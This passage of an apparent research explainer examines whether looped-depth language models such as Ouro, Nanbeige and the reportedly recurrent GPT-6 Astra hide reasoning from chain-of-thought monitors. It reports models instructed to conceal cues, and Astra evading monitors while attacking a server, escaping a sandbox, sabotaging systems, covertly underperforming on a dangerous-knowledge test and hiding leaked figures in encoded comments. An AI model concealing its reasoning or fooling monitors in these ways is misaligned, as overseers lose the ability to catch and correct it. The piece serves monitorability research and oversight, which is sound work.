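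Wang and colleagues calculate this for each question and average over the questions where the cue helped. Missed cases lower the score but false alarms don't, so a monitor that flagged everything would get 100%. A chain of thought that makes a reader suspicious without openly mentioning the cue also counts as a miss.

Each task has three versions. One has no special instruction, one tells the model to conceal the cue's influence, and one tells it that a monitor is looking for that influence.

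### Ouro with four, six and eight loops

Wang and colleagues tested the Ouro models trained for long reasoning, the only openly available models they knew of that could both reason well and run with different loop counts. They used four, six and eight loops. They left out two loops because the models repeated themselves too often on hard questions at that setting. The serving software ran every pass for every token, so Ouro's exit gate had no effect.

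These are the scores, in percent, when the models were told to conceal the cue and the monitor read only the chain of thought:

| Task | 1.4B, 4 loops | 6 loops | 8 loops | 2.6B, 4 loops | 6 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9 | 65.2 | 41.8 | 73.6 | 79.3 | 57.9 |
| Science | 40.8 | 33.3 | 23.6 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 43.8 |
| Engineering | 54.4 | 47.6 | 43.6 | 47.1 | 50.8 | 43.1 |
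| Health | 39.4 | 54.7 | 59.3 | 39.3 | 38.0 | 32.9 |
| Safety | 10.0 | 7.9 | 9.0 | 19.7 | 15.2 | 19.7 |
| Law Judgment | 93.2 | 94.5 | 94.6 | 92.8 | 92.0 | 90.3 |
| Knowledge | 92.2 | 93.2 | 89.1 | 93.9 | 95.9 | 92.0 |
| Preference | 99.1 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 95.8 | 96.6 | 97.2 |

The smaller model's scores on Logic, Science and Engineering fell with each increase in the loop count. The larger model's scores on these tasks rose slightly at six loops and fell below their starting point only at eight. Wang and colleagues describe scores on the other five tasks as relatively stable, which is broadly true except that the smaller model's score on Health rose by 20 points.

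When the models were told about the monitor, both again scored lower on Logic, Science and Engineering with eight loops than with four. The two largest drops were about 20 points each, from 62.4% to 42.5% for the smaller model on Engineering and from 74.6% to 54.8% for the larger model on Logic.

Some of the decline appears even without an instruction to hide anything. On Science, the smaller model fell from 49.5% to 32.8% and the larger one from 66.2% to 50.0%. But without an instruction, the average over all eight tasks fell by only 2.3 points for the smaller model and 0.3 for the larger, compared with 4.7 to 6.3 points with either instruction.

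The drop on Logic is the most striking, but it comes from the smallest set, with only 50 questions run four times each. The scores cover only the questions where the cue helped at all three loop counts. The direction of the drop is more reliable than its size, since the score fell for both models and under both instructions.

Eight loops is twice Ouro's default, and Blayney and colleagues found that the block's behaviour drifts when it runs for longer than usual. The extra loops may therefore have changed what Ouro writes because they exceeded its usual number, and a model trained for eight loops might behave differently. Comparing three loops with four would avoid this problem, and Ouro does nearly as well with three as with four on most tests.

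### Accuracy and length

With the instruction to conceal, accuracy did not fall between four loops and eight. The smaller model averaged 66.7% over the eight tasks with four loops and 67.2% with eight, and the larger model averaged 76.1% and 77.0%. This is evidence against the possibility that the models reasoned worse at eight loops and lost track of the cue, which would lower the score without any hidden reasoning.

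Wang and colleagues also checked whether the score fell most where accuracy changed most. Across 32 cases (eight tasks, two models and two kinds of instruction), the rank correlation between the change in score and the change in accuracy was −0.13, not statistically significant (p = 0.49).

Length could also matter, because a shorter text gives the monitor less to read. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that models become easier to monitor as they think longer. But Ouro did not generally write less with more loops. Under the instruction to conceal, the smaller model's average output grew from 3,745 tokens to 4,177, and the larger model's stayed at about 3,500. The correlation between changes in length and changes in the score was 0.25, again not significant (p = 0.17).

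The larger model on Logic is an exception. Its average output fell from 9,019 tokens to 7,561, so length may explain part of its lower score. The smaller model's score fell much more on the same task even though its outputs were slightly longer, so length can't be the main cause there.

These checks rule out the simple explanation that looping makes the text shorter and the shorter text hides the cue. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* describes a concern that looping will make written reasoning sparser and harder to interpret. Ouro is a weak test of this because it learned to write out its reasoning with four loops, not eight. With eight, it may still write long solutions whether or not they are necessary.

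### What a missing mention means

In one logic puzzle, Ouro's chain of thought referred to the user's guess 22 times with four loops, six times with six loops and never with eight. Wang and colleagues found a similar shift in other examples. Ouro tended to treat the guess openly as its target answer with four loops, but with more loops it tended to present the guess as a check on its own work or leave it out. They chose these examples to illustrate the pattern, and they don't claim to know what causes it.

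The results without any cue give little support to one possible explanation, that Ouro did more of the reasoning inside the loop. Going from four loops to eight raised the smaller model's average accuracy on the original questions from 27.0% to 28.1%, and the larger model's from 34.7% to 36.7%. If the extra loops had done much of the reasoning, we would expect the models to solve clearly more problems or write clearly less. Copying an answer from the prompt also takes very little computation, so a model doesn't need eight loops to do it without mentioning it in the chain of thought.

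These results fit better with a change in what Ouro discloses. In Korbak and colleagues' terms, the extra loops seem to have weakened the model's propensity to mention the cue, and there is no sign that they reduced its need to reason in writing.

This may also help explain why the effect depends on the task. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought* found that models have less control over their written reasoning when they need it to answer correctly. In Law Judgment, Knowledge and Preference, the model has to combine the added fact with the question, so the fact naturally appears in its working. Scores on these tasks stayed near or above 90% at every loop count. When the user has supplied the answer, the model can write a plausible solution without mentioning the user's guess. But Health and Safety also supply the answer and didn't show the same consistent decline,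 so this can't be the whole explanation. Safety scores were already so low that they had little room to fall.

The text sometimes contains other clues. On an engineering question, the smaller model with eight loops chose the user's answer without mentioning the guess, but wrote that it couldn't reach that answer with the formulas it knew. A careful reader would suspect that the answer came from somewhere else. The text monitor that Ferreira and colleagues trained used this kind of mismatch between working and answer, but the monitorability score doesn't count it.

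Wang and colleagues also tested Huginn on 700 GSM8K problems, with between 4 and 64 passes. It scored below 1% at every setting, but it often followed instructions badly and repeated itself. In some cases it wrote a false equation ending in the user's number, such as 11 − 6 − 2 = 15. It seemed to copy the number without reasoning about it, so there was nothing for the monitor to find, and the low scores aren't evidence of concealment. Wang and colleagues therefore left Huginn out of their main results.

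### When the monitor sees only the answer

Some monitors can't read the chain of thought and have to rely on the final answer. For the smaller Ouro model, these monitors became much less useful with more loops, even when the model wasn't instructed to conceal anything. Their average score fell from 33.0% with four loops to 16.9% with eight. On Preference, it fell from 46.2% to 2.6%, while a monitor reading the chain of thought scored 100% throughout.

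The reason seems to be that the final answers became shorter. In one Preference example, the answer shrank from 156 tokens, with an explanation, to six, even though the prompt had asked for an explanation. The reasoning before the answer still discussed the user's preference. Wang and colleagues note that answers did not shorten in every run. The larger model's average score from final answers hardly changed, so the effect may be specific to the smaller model when it runs outside its usual loop count. A monitor that reads activations would use different evidence, but a probe could detect a cue merely because it is present in the prompt, as Fatima showed with a leaked reward.

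### A looped model beside ordinary ones

Nanbeige4.2-3B always runs its 22 layers twice, so Wang and colleagues couldn't change its loop count. They compared it with six ordinary models instead. Two had a similar number of parameters, two a similar number of stored layers, and two a similar effective depth.

The table gives average scores over the eight tasks, again for a monitor reading only the chain of thought. The Ouro rows are the four-loop results from the earlier experiment.

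| Model | Effective depth | No instruction | Told to conceal | Told of a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.2-3B (looped) | 44 | 81.4 | 78.8 | 95.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 32 | 70.3 | 76.9 | 90.5 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 42 | 72.5 | 66.2 | 80.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 24 | 67.2 | 69.5 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 24 | 66.1 | 69.4 | 85.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 40 | 73.4 | 79.3 | 89.0 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 47 | 76.9 | 75.4 | 93.5 |
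| Ouro-1.4B (looped) | 96 | 71.0 | 63.4 | 69.3 |
| Ouro-2.6B (looped) | 192 | 72.2 | 64.3 | 68.8 |

When told to conceal the cue, Nanbeige4.2-3B averaged 78.75%, while the six ordinary models averaged between 66.22% and 79.25%. It had the highest average in the other two versions. These results show no sign that looping made this model's reasoning less revealing.

But the models also differ in their training data, later training, type of attention and ability. The six ordinary models differ by up to 13 points when instructed to conceal, so these other differences could easily hide a moderate effect of looping. A better comparison would be between two models trained in the same way, one with a loop and one without.

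Depth is another reason not to expect much from this test. Nanbeige4.2-3B sends each token through 44 layers, three fewer than GLM-4.7-Flash, so its loop gives it no unusual room for hidden reasoning. The result is therefore encouraging for reusing weights in a fairly shallow network, but it is weak evidence about models with many more passes.

Ouro is much deeper. Its averages are lower than those of all six ordinary models when it is told to conceal the cue or told about a monitor, but without a special instruction it falls in the middle of the group. This comparison is even rougher because Ouro comes from another developer and its averages cover only questions where the cue helped at all three loop counts.

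Surprisingly, the last column shows that telling the models about a monitor raised the average scores of Nanbeige4.2-3B and all six ordinary models. Wang and colleagues suggest that the instruction backfired because models discussed their attempt to hide the cue in the text the monitor was reading. High scores under this instruction may therefore reflect clumsy concealment more than openness. Models may become better at concealment. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that GPT-6 Astra followed instructions to modify its reasoning in 60.9% of cases, up from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

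### A result that points the other way

Nick Kuhn, evhu and Alek Westover reached a less reassuring conclusion, limited to one setting, in their post of 18 September 2026, *Deep recurrent models are less robustly CoT-monitorable than normal CoT models in a setting*. Wang and colleagues describe the post as part of early work that studies looped architectures through post-training, the training that follows learning to predict text. They themselves tested finished models and changed only the prompt and, for Ouro, the number of loops.

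Both findings can be true, because the post is about deep recurrence, while Nanbeige4.2-3B makes just two passes and is no deeper than some ordinary models. A released model's behaviour also depends on how its developers trained it, and further training could teach the same architecture to rely more on its hidden passes or to reveal less in its text.

The word "robustly" matters too, because two models can be equally easy to monitor in normal use but differ when something pushes them to hide their reasoning. On average, extra loops make Ouro only slightly harder to monitor in normal use, but the effect is larger when the model is told to conceal its reasoning. A safety test that only measured ordinary behaviour would miss most of the difference.

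The effect of looping is also hard to separate from that of general ability. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, argues that models do more without written reasoning as they get better at predicting text, and that looping can add to this. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) likewise found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought, although it calls its measures imperfect proxies for monitorability. If a developer adds loops and the model becomes both more capable and harder to monitor, any other improvement that made it equally capable could have caused some of the same loss in monitorability. Ouro's experiment avoids this problem better than the others because the weights stay the same and accuracy barely changes. However, it is also the weakest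 test of what looping can do, because the model never learned to use the extra passes.

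## Does GPT-6 Astra already reason in hidden loops?

GPT-6 Astra may be the first leading commercial model with a loop across depth. OpenAI released it on 3 September 2026. Two days earlier, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* had described a technique that improved Astra's performance but would make it and similar models reveal less of their thinking. An anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development identified the technique as recurrent depth, according to *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026).

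OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied on X a few hours later because he wanted to stop confused reporting from setting off a race toward models that can't be monitored. He said the depth of the computation graph in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He added that chain-of-thought monitoring was getting harder, for reasons that did not depend on architecture.

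Hashim notes that Pachocki did not deny using recurrence, and that OpenAI answered a request for more detail by pointing back to his post. Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, reports that Pachocki and several other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, and that Pachocki promised to share more about the architecture later. Their statement comes close to confirming that Astra uses looping. But Tomek Korbak, who now works at OpenAI, wrote that the day a leading lab trains a frontier-scale recurrent language model would be one of the darkest in the current AI era, and that "this day is not today". Both statements can be true if Korbak meant a model that can loop at length and Astra makes only a few passes.

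| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Astra uses recurrent depth | One anonymous source; OpenAI's replies are consistent with limited use |
| Its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki's post, which gives no layer counts |
| It is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, its predecessor | OpenAI's own tests |
| It repeats layers two to four times | An outside writer's guess |
| Looping made it harder to monitor | An inference that OpenAI rejects |

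In one of the first reactions, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that the news, if true, might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He had helped investigate the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, an investigation that relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning. He acknowledged that Astra's recurrence seemed limited, but worried mainly that OpenAI would extend it until a model reasoned almost entirely in activations. His colleague Buck Shlegeris likewise warned that OpenAI could now increase the recurrence massively. Several of the experts Kahn interviewed also worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

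### Is a short loop different from a taller stack?

On his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander explains the case for Pachocki's reassurance. He counts a repeated layer the same as a separate one. If working out an evil plan took 1,000 layers of processing, a 100-layer model looped ten times could do it without writing anything down, but so could a model with 1,000 separate layers.

GPT-2 had 48 layers and GPT-3 had 96, and nobody treated the increase as a safety scandal. If GPT-4 had 120 layers and Astra has 180, to use Alexander's made-up numbers, it makes little difference for monitoring whether the extra 60 are new layers or repeats.

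The trend in open models supports this. Sheffield and colleagues' figures imply that ordinary scaling doubles depth every three to four years. Astra came out three and a half years after GPT-4, so we would expect it to be about twice as deep even without loops.

However, Pachocki compared Astra with GPT-4, while the concern about monitoring comes from comparing it with GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol were half as deep as GPT-4 and Astra twice as deep, both would be within a factor of two of GPT-4, but Astra would be four times as deep as Sol. OpenAI also hasn't published GPT-4's depth, so outsiders can't convert the ratio into a number of layers.

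Baert (2026), in *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth…*, also points out that Pachocki didn't say whether his figure covers one token or a whole response. The figure therefore doesn't rule out a shared cache that lets hidden computation continue from token to token. Baert has no evidence that Astra's cache works this way. One reader replied that if it did, OpenAI's statements would border on outright lies.

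Even if we knew exactly how Astra reasons, the next model could reason differently. Alexander expects compute demands to hold back longer loops for now, because each extra pass uses compute that could go toward writing more tokens. He also thinks developers can't yet train a model to do without written reasoning, since models learn much of how to reason from human text. Both obstacles could shrink as training methods improve.

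### Does the word "neuralese" fit?

Much of the alarm came from the word "neuralese", which refers to reasoning that a model carries out in its own internal vectors, in a form people can't reliably read. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander helped write, made the term widely known. In the scenario, an AI company gives its models "neuralese recurrence" in March 2027, adding a high-bandwidth thought process alongside the written scratchpad.

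The word "neuralese" is more useful when it refers only to models that can continue a long chain of reasoning in vectors without having to write any of it down, as Coconut does on a small scale. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon argued that any computation inside a network is neuralese, and that every new model gets better at it. That definition is too broad, because it also covers GPT-2.

On the public evidence, Astra doesn't fit this narrower meaning. It still writes out its reasoning on hard problems, and if Pachocki's figure covers whole responses, its hidden chains are at most about twice as long as GPT-4's. Micah Carroll, another OpenAI researcher, said it was false that the company uses neuralese models. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, had called the first report very bad if true. After Pachocki's post, he said the architecture was less bad than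 he had assumed, but he still urged companies not to go further in this direction.

### How much less Astra's reasoning reveals

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the release says that Astra is less monitorable than Sol, controls its chain of thought better and is less likely to write anything incriminating there. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) details two groups of tests, one in which OpenAI did nothing to discourage openness and another in which it pushed the model to evade its monitors.

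In the first group, a second model monitored Astra's behaviour, for example to work out whether a hint had changed its answer or whether it had cheated on a coding task. When this monitor could read only the chain of thought, it did worse on Astra than on Sol for most lengths of reasoning, mainly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing. The gap narrowed when OpenAI compared longer texts of similar length.

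But on some tests, length didn't explain everything. In one set of health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its chain of thought seemed unrelated to that opinion. This resembles what Wang and colleagues saw in Ouro, which, when run with more loops, sometimes presented the user's guess as a check on its own work.

A monitor that saw only actions and outputs did better with Astra than with Sol, partly because Astra was clumsier. In one task, both models leaked the same confidential figures. Sol hid them in acrostics and image captions, while Astra usually put them in encoded comments that were easy to spot.

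OpenAI also measured how well the models could follow rules about their own chain of thought, such as avoiding certain words. In texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compliance was 1.7% for GPT-5.5, 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra. Comparing similar lengths matters because shorter texts are easier to control. In one example, Astra worked through a physics problem while alternating capital and lower-case letters, as instructed. In another, OpenAI told it to think about anything except a history question. Astra wrote about sunlight on a desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly. The history question mainly required recall, so it is weaker evidence of hidden reasoning than the physics problem is of control.

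The largest failures of monitoring came from the second group of tests. In each one, OpenAI instructed Astra to do something a monitor ought to catch:

| Task | Monitor reading only the chain of thought | Monitor that also saw actions |
|---|---|---|
| Attack a decoy server, after learning that a monitor reads its reasoning | Caught far fewer attacks than the 100% it caught without the warning | Caught every attack |
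| Escape a sandbox during a coding job without detection | Missed cases mainly when Astra used little reasoning | Caught every escape |
| Secretly sabotage a copy of OpenAI's systems | Missed many more cases than with Sol, especially when Astra had step-by-step guidance | A specialised monitor caught nearly all |
| Deliberately fail a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it | Caught under 11%, compared with nearly 100% for Sol | OpenAI's standard monitor caught almost none |

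In the first task, OpenAI didn't tell Astra to hide anything, but Astra wrote much less when it knew about the monitor. Some successful attacks at the highest reasoning settings had no chain of thought. These results are evidence of what the model tends to do, as well as what it can do. The last task is probably the most worrying, because a deliberate wrong answer looks the same as an honest mistake. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly.

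These results measure what a model can do when instructed to. OpenAI says Astra is less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall, and gives this as a reason for releasing the model despite the weaker monitoring.

### Could the written text contain a code?

A model could also hide reasoning inside innocent-looking text, which is called steganography. To test for this, OpenAI gave Astra a programming job and a secret mathematics problem. Astra had to hide the numerical answer in its code without a monitor detecting that it had worked on the problem. The researchers chose problems that Astra needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, so it couldn't produce the answer immediately. Astra solved them, but a monitor with access to both its reasoning and its actions detected the hidden work every time.

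OpenAI infers that evasion may be largely limited to harmful tasks that a model can do without written reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes detailed reviews of new AI models, disagrees. In *GPT-6 Astra: the system card, alignment and what comes next*, he calls the claim that Astra can't do steganography unjustified, and argues that a model can need written reasoning for a harmful task without having to write anything incriminating. For example, a revolutionary could keep train schedules and the price of eggs in a notebook that the secret police read, as long as the notes didn't include their purpose.

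This is a good objection to OpenAI's inference. The mathematics problems were a poor test of such a strategy, because any work on them was unrelated to the programming job, and the monitor was checking for unrelated work. A harmful plan that needed the same calculations as the legitimate job would be much harder to notice. But the test shows that Astra can't hide a long calculation completely, and a model able to reason at length in its activations would not have needed to write the calculation down.

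### What Astra can do without writing

Tests without written reasoning more directly measure the computation Astra does between words. OpenAI has no plans to release a setting that turns reasoning off, so outside testers tell Astra to answer immediately and check that the reported count of reasoning tokens is zero.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used mathematics competition problems to measure each model's time horizon, which is how long a person needs for problems that the model gets right half the time. OpenAI reports in the system card that Astra's horizon was 30.9 minutes and Sol's was 3.6 minutes. Before Astra, this kind of horizon had doubled about once a year, so the difference amounts to roughly three years of progress. AISI warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the figure. AISI also had limited time and did not test whether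 Astra could evade monitors.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* (2026) covers a much wider range of benchmarks, 37 in total. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, which left too few hard tasks to fit a reliable curve. The initial estimate for tasks with short answers was 2.5 hours. The researchers considered this too high and added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks lasting from 2 to 96 hours, on which they assumed Astra would score zero. This reduced the estimate to 19 minutes, with a range of 8 minutes to an hour. Their best guess is 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3.0 minutes for GPT-5.5.

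One commenter objected that the upper limit comes almost entirely from the imaginary zeros, and that the data only support a horizon of more than about eight minutes. That seems right. The scores on individual benchmarks are easier to interpret:

| Test, without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chained lookups of up to ten steps | 63% | 100% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
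| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64% | 89% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract patterns) | 1% | 55% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (arithmetic grids) | 3% | 15% |

The chained lookups sound much like the box puzzle, and Astra no longer makes mistakes on them. But it still fails most sudoku and KenKen puzzles, many of which people solve in a few minutes. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, also tested Astra, and the same commenter read his results as showing unusually uneven skills. A single time horizon hides this unevenness, but monitoring a model requires knowing which kinds of hidden reasoning it is good at.

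The researchers also added the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt as filler after each competition problem, which raised Astra's accuracy by about 12 points. A shared cache could produce this gain, but filler can also help an ordinary transformer, so we can't infer from this result how Astra's cache works.

### Longer chains of facts

For *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without…*, Subramani wrote new questions to reduce the risk that Astra had seen them in training. He ran 24 prompts, with 540 samples per model. One group of questions asks for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. A capital city's airport is named after the inventor. The easiest version names the city. In the others, the model has to identify the city from a river, from another city on that river, or from a famous person born in that other city.

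| Where the question starts | Steps needed | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital city | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| The river | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| Another city on the river | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| A person born in that city | 6 | 20% | 0% |

The step counts come from breaking each question into single facts and one count of letters. Subramani estimates that Astra can do four or five steps when some of the facts are fairly obscure, compared with two or three for Sol. He says the study isn't systematic, and it is small, with only 20 or 50 samples per question, but the differences are much too large to be due to chance.

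Subramani thinks a person who knew the facts could answer any of these questions in under two minutes, so Astra's 30-minute horizon in mathematics doesn't carry over to chains of facts. For safety, he would rather know how many steps a dangerous action takes. He guesses that simple underperformance on a test takes at most three steps, while a model would need many to copy itself out of a company's servers.

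Baert tested arithmetic with LatentMathBench. The prompt lists a long series of operations on up to four variables, such as "b = b - d", and the model has to give one variable's final value immediately. Astra's accuracy fell to 50% at a series length about four times that of Sol and seven times that of GPT-4.

Baert later found that Astra was taking shortcuts on long problems with only one variable, predicting the final value from statistical patterns without doing every step. Multiplication and division make some results much more common than others, so Baert wrote new versions that use only swaps, or only addition, subtraction and bitwise XOR. Every model scored lower on these, but Astra's chains were still about three times as long as the other models'.

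Shortcuts therefore explain part of Astra's original lead but not most of it. The revised tests also don't prove that Astra performs the steps one after another. Each swap is a permutation, and a model can combine permutations in pairs, so a chain three times as long doesn't require three times the depth.

### Depth, ability or training?

According to Korbak, OpenAI attributes the fall in Astra's monitorability to a jump in intelligence, not to architecture or to training that directly rewarded or punished the chain of thought. In the system card, OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't account for Astra's greater control over its text. The company also found that this control correlates with the ability to answer without any reasoning.

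The breadth of Astra's gains supports OpenAI's account. Astra improved on graduate-level science questions, which depend heavily on knowledge, as well as on chained lookups. A more capable model also needs to write less, just as a mathematician skips steps that a student would write out.

But Subramani finds this explanation empty, because some specific mechanism must let the model carry out more steps before it answers. He suggests that a loop gives the model several chances to look up facts stored in its early layers. This is plausible because Kohli and colleagues' small looped model learned to combine separate facts when ordinary models could not. If looping works the same way in Astra, it could help with chains of facts far more than the total depth suggests. Subramani therefore thinks OpenAI should worry more about loops, even short ones.

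The size of the jump is also evidence that general ability isn't the whole explanation. Based on progress on other tasks, Mowshowitz would have expected Astra's horizon in mathematics to be between five and nine minutes, not 30. He calls the unexplained part "dark matter". Redwood Research says that the cause of the fall in monitorability is unclear, but that the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor.

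Training is the third candidate explanation, and it best fits Astra's control over its text. A loop doesn't obviously make a model write less when it learns that someone is watching. OpenAI found that Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models, and it is still investigating why. It is fairly confident that no significant part of the training graded the chain of thought directly, but indirect pressure is harder to rule out. Pachocki has written that models' reasoning increasingly blends with messages to people, other AIs and tools, and that developers have to supervise many of those messages. Training a model to write acceptable messages could also change how it writes its private reasoning. Mowshowitz adds that recent training data may contain many descriptions of AI companies reading their models' thoughts.

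These explanations can all be partly true. Extra passes could make Astra better at answering without written reasoning, and the spare capacity could help it follow a rule about the text while solving a problem. Control and unwritten reasoning would then rise together, as OpenAI found, and architecture would still be one of the causes. The correlation can't distinguish the effect of depth from that of general ability.

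OpenAI could better separate the effects of looping and training by building two models that are identical except for the loop and giving both the same tests. In the system card's discussion of monitorability, OpenAI states its confidence about the architecture but doesn't describe such an experiment. Until outsiders can see one, the most reasonable view is that looping probably helped Astra reason without writing, by an unknown amount, while training probably did more to change what it reveals.

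### Should anyone rely on written reasoning?

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI questioned whether the chain of thought was worth defending as a principle. He thinks it was always too fragile to be a long-term safeguard, and that a strategy that depends on it will eventually fail. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that a tool's eventual failure is no reason to break it early when nothing can replace it. Achiam answered that getting the whole field to coordinate around such a brittle technique was a bad strategy.

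Achiam is probably right about the long term, since even OpenAI's preferred explanation implies that more capable models will write down less of what they compute. But Shavit's point matters more for decisions about the next few models. Roon predicted that monitors based on a model's internals would outperform chain-of-thought monitors within a year. Greenblatt doubted it, and noted that this could also happen because the chain of thought had lost nearly all its value. Nanda, an interpretability researcher, called the chain of thought the best current tool for safety. He isn't very worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective layers, but he thinks a gradual move towards many loops would be very bad.

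People on several sides of this argument want companies to disclose more. Redwood Research proposes that developers report how much hidden reasoning and communication their architectures allow, using its measure of opaque serial depth. This would include the greatest depth a system reaches in practice. Redwood would also find it useful to know the usual range of depths and the greatest depth at which the model still works well, since the latter would show how far an operator could increase the number of loops. It also wants developers to say when they train a shallow model on the outputs of a much deeper one, because the shallow model might inherit some of the deeper one's problems.

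By this standard, Pachocki's sentence is a useful start. To make it checkable, OpenAI would have to define depth, apply the claim to a whole response, including anything passed through the cache, and choose a reference model whose design is public. None of this would require publishing Astra's full architecture. Redwood also sees a doubling of depth differently from Alexander, because a loop can double depth in a single release, which leaves less time to adapt the monitors.

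Pachocki has called for mandatory safety standards, with auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce them. OpenAI says it will not accept further losses of monitorability "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's alignment carries over to new situations, but it doesn't specify the limit.
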